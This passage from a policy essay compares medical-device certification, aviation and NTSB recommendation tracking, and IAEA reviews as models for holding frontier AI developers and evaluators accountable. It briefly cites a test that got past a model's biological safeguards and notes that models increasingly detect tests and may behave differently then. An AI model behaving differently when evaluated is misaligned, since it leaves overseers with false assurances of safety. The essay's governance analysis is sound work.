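The 2017 regulation was partly a response to a scandal in which certification failed. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) spent years illegally selling breast implants containing industrial silicone, as National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* recounts. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and did not examine the implants or the company's business records.

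The French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010 and PIP became insolvent, so women who wanted compensation sought it from the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She claimed €40,000, arguing that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered that PIP was not using an approved silicone if it had checked the company's delivery notes and invoices.

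Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law at the time, Directive 93/42, required of a certifier. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) gave three answers:

- A notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records.
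- If there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. These included making sure that the manufacturer followed its approved quality system, and deciding whether it could keep its certificate.
- The notified body's role was meant to protect patients, but national law determined whether patients could claim damages from it. National rules had to treat such claims no worse than similar domestic ones, and could not make them practically impossible.

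The women's success therefore depended heavily on where they sued. Medtech Insight's *European Court Weighs In On TÜV Rheinland PIP Case* (2017) said TÜV Rheinland had already had a "nightmare time in national courts". Mrs Schmitt lost her case in Germany later that year. In 2020, however, the same court accepted in another PIP case that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients under German tort law. The Paris Court of Appeal held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

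The second answer is the most useful for AI. A certifier could rely on a manufacturer's paperwork only until it had evidence of a problem. The 2017 regulation goes further and makes unannounced audits compulsory, so a notified body can no longer argue in its defence that it always had to give notice.

### Could an AI evaluator be liable?

An evaluator of a frontier model is less exposed to liability than TÜV Rheinland was. In that case, the Court of Justice based its reasoning on the notified body's role in a legal procedure that exists to protect patients. Article 55 of the AI Act gives outside evaluators no such role, and although the Code does, it is voluntary. The new Product Liability Directive mainly covers manufacturers and others who supply a product, so it would not normally apply to a firm that only tests one.

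Someone injured with a model's help could sue the evaluator only under national law, usually for negligence. They would typically have to show that the evaluator owed them a duty of care, did its work carelessly and thereby caused the injury. Causation would be hard to prove, because the developer decides whether to release the model and might have released it even after a careful evaluation.

However, an evaluator could increase its own risk of liability by claiming more than its tests support. Suppose the biosecurity laboratory in the earlier example accidentally tests a version with a stronger filter than the one on sale, finds no failures, and publicly declares the model "safe". An injured person could argue that the laboratory invited the public to rely on its word. French law might be relatively favourable to this claim, because people outside a contract can sometimes sue in tort when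 a breach of it harms them. A laboratory that states exactly which version it tested, how often, and what it could not see gives people much less reason to rely on it for anything else.

The developer could also sue the laboratory for breach of contract. A notified body that certifies a medical device containing a language model is in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland, though only for the device. *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, by Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, examines what the PIP judgment means for private certification in EU law generally. If the EU ever gave frontier-model evaluators a formal role in protecting the public, the judgment would be an obvious starting point for claims against them.

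More liability would give evaluators a reason to look harder, but it could also drive them out of the field. METR has 32 staff and could not compensate the victims of a serious attack. Notified bodies for medical devices must carry liability insurance unless the state assumes the liability, but insurers may not know how to price the risk that an evaluator misses a danger in an AI model. Brundage and colleagues propose "targeted safe harbors" that would protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices, without leaving a gap in liability. A sensible version would protect an evaluator who honestly missed a danger, but not one who ignored clear evidence of it.

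### Aviation: one deadline for the reply, another for the verdict

Accident investigators cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline. Their authority comes mostly from their independence. *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) requires them to be functionally independent of aviation regulators and of anyone else whose interests could conflict with their work, and bars them from seeking or taking instructions from anybody.

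Accident investigators also do not need an invitation. The law requires an investigation into nearly every civil aviation accident and into every "serious incident", meaning one in which an accident was highly probable, such as a near collision. METR, by contrast, needed OpenAI's invitation to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

Air accident investigators may not assign blame, and their safety recommendations create no presumption of liability. This makes it easier for pilots and engineers to talk openly. It also lets a manufacturer accept a recommendation without this being treated in court as an admission of liability.

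They can issue recommendations at any stage, without waiting for the final report. Article 18, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, sets out what happens next:

1. The recipient must acknowledge the recommendation and reply within 90 days of receiving it. The reply must describe what the recipient has done or is considering, and how long it will take where appropriate. If it plans to do nothing, it must give its reasons.
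2. Within 60 days of receiving the reply, the investigators must tell the recipient whether they consider it adequate. If they disagree with a decision to do nothing, they must explain why.
3. The investigators must record the replies, and the recipient must monitor its own progress.

If a manufacturer received a recommendation on 4 January 2027, it would have to reply by 4 April. If it replied that day, the investigators would have until 3 June to judge the reply. A platform under the Digital Services Act has only one month to answer its auditor, but no one has a deadline for telling it whether its answer is good enough.

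A manufacturer can refuse a recommendation and still comply with Article 18, as long as it replies on time and gives its reasons. Member states must set penalties for breaking the regulation, but these do not make a recommendation binding. The usual way to make one binding is through an aviation regulator, which can require every airline to replace a faulty part. Investigators therefore address many recommendations to regulators, including the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA.

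Anyone can search the EU's database of safety recommendations, but it was set up to show the replies only to organisations that receive recommendations. EASA partly makes up for this by publishing a yearly review, such as the *2024 Annual Safety Recommendations Review* (2024), which covers the recommendations addressed to it and its replies.

### How the American investigators grade replies

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in aviation and other transport. Its *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* asks recipients to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the recommendation is urgent, and to send updates at least once a year. Some government bodies are legally required to reply, as PHMSA, the US regulator of pipelines and hazardous materials, acknowledges in *Aviation Recommendations*.

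The NTSB gives every recommendation a status, which changes as the recipient responds. The main ones in NTSB's *Status Explanation* would fit AI findings well. The last column applies them to the laboratory that got past a model's biological safeguards in 30 of 100 attempts:

| Status | What it means | What could earn it in the AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Open, acceptable response | The planned action would satisfy the recommendation once complete | The company promises to retrain its filter by 15 February |
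| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the board wants it to reconsider | The company calls the test unrealistic but offers no evidence |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient has done what the board recommended | The company retrains the filter, and an outside retest shows that it works |
| Closed, acceptable alternate action | The recipient has met the same goal in another way | Instead of vetting researchers, the company blocks detailed biology answers for everyone |
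| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient has convinced the board that it was right to reject the recommendation | The company proves that the laboratory tested an outdated version |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient still refuses, and more discussion would be pointless | The company releases the model unchanged and will not discuss it further |

The "reconsidered" status is particularly valuable because investigators can be wrong. A company with a good argument can get a recommendation closed without acting on it, and this does not count as a failure in the record. Recipients that never reply get a separate status.

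### How often recipients comply

The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* counts 113 recommendations that the board closed as acceptable that year and 12 that it closed as unacceptable, so about 90% of these closures were favourable. This is not the acceptance rate for all NTSB recommendations, because those that a recipient is resisting can stay open for years.

In 2025, the NTSB closed 15 recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. It rated the FAA's response acceptable in nine cases and unacceptable in six. Another 60 recommendations were still open at the end of the year with a response rated unacceptable, so the closed cases alone leave out most of the disagreement.

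Longer-term figures are also mixed. AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* reported a success rate of almost 82% when the board had issued about 12,100 recommendations. The board has now issued more than 15,800. The Arnolt Center for Investigative Journalism's *Up in the Air* examined 25 years of NTSB recommendations to the FAA and found that nearly a quarter were either closed after an unacceptable FAA response or replaced with new ones after a later crash. Not all of the replaced recommendations had been refused, but some concerned problems that were still unsolved when another aircraft crashed.

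Recipients can also take a long time to comply. In September 2022, a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing all ten people on board. Part of its controls had come apart in flight, and a small lock ring was missing. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the manufacturer later revised its maintenance manual so that mechanics always replace the ring during repairs, and warned operators about unapproved seals. The board closed the three recommendations in April 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash.

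An airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations that March, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The NTSB issued 50 more with its final report in January 2026. Six months later, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the country was "no closer today" to addressing many of the safety gaps, as WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026) reported. She could say so publicly because the NTSB does not depend on the recipients of its recommendations for work. An AI evaluator that criticised a developer in the same way might lose access to the developer's models.

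### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

None of this helps unless the regulator can judge the manufacturer's work. The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets the manufacturer's employees do some of the checks on the FAA's behalf.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. During development, Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful, but key FAA officials did not understand how much it had changed. The FAA had delegated much of the assessment to Boeing.

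Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA warned pilots about the danger and estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It still allowed the aircraft to fly while Boeing worked on new software. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf and strengthened their protection from pressure by their employers.

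Frontier models do not need approval, so the Commission has not delegated that task to their developers. But its AI Office similarly gets most of its information about a model from the developer or from evaluators the developer chose. A mistake like Boeing's could happen if an evaluator tested a model in November and the developer gave it new tools in December. The evaluator's report would still be accurate about the November version, but it could seriously mislead anyone who used it to judge the version on sale.

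After the first crash, the FAA had identified the danger and estimated how severe it was, but it underestimated how soon it had to act. The AI Office would take the same kind of risk if it confirmed a serious weakness in a model and then gave the developer several months to fix it while the model stayed on sale.

### Nuclear power: inspectors who come back

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends teams of experts from other countries to review nuclear plants and national regulators, but only when a government invites them. A team reviewing a plant usually spends two to three weeks there. It interviews staff, watches them work and compares what it sees with the agency's safety standards. It then makes recommendations and suggestions.

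Another team visits about a year and a half later and marks each issue as resolved, making satisfactory progress, or making insufficient progress. The report on the plant normally becomes public unless the government objects. The operator is responsible for making the changes and the team judges them, but only the national regulator can shut the plant down or force the operator to act.

An EU directive requires each member country to invite an international review of its nuclear safety framework and regulator at least every ten years, but the countries still choose how to respond.

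Japan's experience shows that a recommendation can achieve little without pressure to act on it. In 2007 an IAEA team asked the country to clarify the roles of its two main nuclear safety bodies. Their responsibilities were still unclear when a tsunami caused the Fukushima disaster in March 2011. Clearer roles might not have prevented the disaster, but Japan's government later acknowledged that the divided responsibilities had been a problem. It created a new, more independent regulator in 2012.

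Return visits would be useful for AI companies, although 18 months is far too long to wait for a repaired filter. They would suit problems that take longer to fix, such as an unclear rule on who can stop a release or the lack of an internal audit team. An outside team could report in January that nobody at a company has the power to stop a dangerous launch, then return in July to check whether somebody now does.

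The teams would have to be different, however, because an OpenAI engineer who spent three weeks inside Anthropic would see some of a direct competitor's most valuable secrets. A Finnish nuclear engineer can inspect a French plant without learning much that would help a Finnish plant take its customers. For AI, government institutes or specialist evaluators would be more suitable.

### How far the comparisons hold

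Frontier AI differs from all three industries in ways that affect which rules the EU could sensibly borrow:

| | Medical devices | Aviation | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable standards | Detailed legal requirements and many technical standards | Detailed requirements for aircraft and their parts | International safety standards and national licence conditions | Few agreed tests, and developers set many of their own limits |
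| Number of firms | Tens of thousands of manufacturers | A few makers of large jets, many airlines | More than 400 reactors in about 30 countries | About 5 to 15 developers, by the assumption of the Code's drafters |
| Speed of change | Certificates last up to five years | Aircraft types fly for decades | Reactors run for decades | New major models roughly every 110 days |
| Study of accidents | Compulsory reports of serious incidents, though a patient's illness can hide a faulty device | Public reports on most accidents | Few major accidents, studied in great depth | A few incidents, which outsiders have studied mainly with the developer's permission |

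**Measurable standards.** A laboratory can test whether an implant contains approved silicone, but no comparable test shows whether a model would give a novice "substantial" help with a pathogen. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, acknowledged that the institute's testers were still far from being able to claim that they could draw out nearly everything a determined user might get from a model. The institute hoped to define in advance which test results would count as dangerous, which would let evaluators compare a model with an agreed limit, as a materials laboratory does.

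Frontier AI has few developers, which makes it easier to track their responses to recommendations. If ten developers each released three models a year, and evaluators made five important recommendations per model, there would be 150 recommendations a year, slightly more than the 131 new ones the NTSB issued in 2025. But with so few developers, each evaluator also has few possible clients, so losing one would hurt its business. A regulator might also hesitate to withdraw a leading model, because doing so could disrupt thousands of businesses.

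Aviation's two deadlines add up to 150 days, and a developer could replace an AI model entirely in that time. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. They also want new reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring between reviews.

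Some findings could have shorter deadlines. The AI Security Institute estimated that light, automated testing takes one to two weeks, including the report, while the most thorough testing can take several weeks. The AI Office could therefore allow two weeks to check whether a developer has fixed a simple filter, and more time to check a claim that needs expert testers.

**Study of accidents.** Aviation investigators can learn from decades of crashes, but frontier AI has caused far fewer well-studied accidents, and waiting for more would be dangerous when one could be a pandemic. Investigators can learn more safely from near misses. The Hugging Face incident would suit a compulsory investigation, even if nobody had been hurt. So would a test in which a model's biological safeguards fail far more often than its developer expected.

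The EU could create an independent investigator for serious AI incidents, with a legal right to enter a company's premises and question its staff. The investigator should be separate from the AI Office because the Office can recommend that the Commission pursue a case that could end in a large fine. If an engineer explains a mistake to the Office, the explanation could be used against the company. Aviation avoids much of this problem by separating safety investigations from proceedings that assign blame.

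### The objection that nobody can certify a model yet

The AI Security Institute wrote that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to give confident assurances that a system is safe. Tests have improved since then, but models have become better at detecting when they are being tested. An evaluator that finds no danger still cannot be confident that there is none.

This is a strong argument against a compulsory certificate for frontier models. Users, hospitals and courts might trust the certificate more than the tests justify, as PIP's patients trusted their implants. Developers could also learn to pass a fixed set of tests without making their models much safer. And if evaluators had to issue a certificate before every launch, they would face great pressure to approve a model whose risks they did not understand.

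The objection does not apply to tracking developers' responses. An evaluator that got past a filter in 30 of 100 attempts can report that weakness without knowing everything else about the model. The developer can then say what it will do about the weakness, and someone else can check whether it did. The NTSB, which does not certify aircraft, works this way.

Immature tests cause some difficulty even here, because somebody has to decide whether a repair is adequate. If the model behaves differently when it detects a test, a retest might miss a weakness that is still there. But whoever judges the repair can record this uncertainty by leaving the finding open, while a certifier has to decide whether to approve the whole model. A convincing test is also much easier to write for one known weakness than for every danger a model might pose.

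The laboratory could give a first opinion on the company's reply, since it knows its own test best. It should not make the final decision, because it may be too attached to its recommendation or too worried about its next contract. The AI Office could decide with help from the scientific panel, or a new investigator could decide for serious incidents. If the company promised on 11 January to retrain its filter but released the model unchanged on 18 January, the finding would move from "open, acceptable response" to "open, unacceptable response" on the day of the release.
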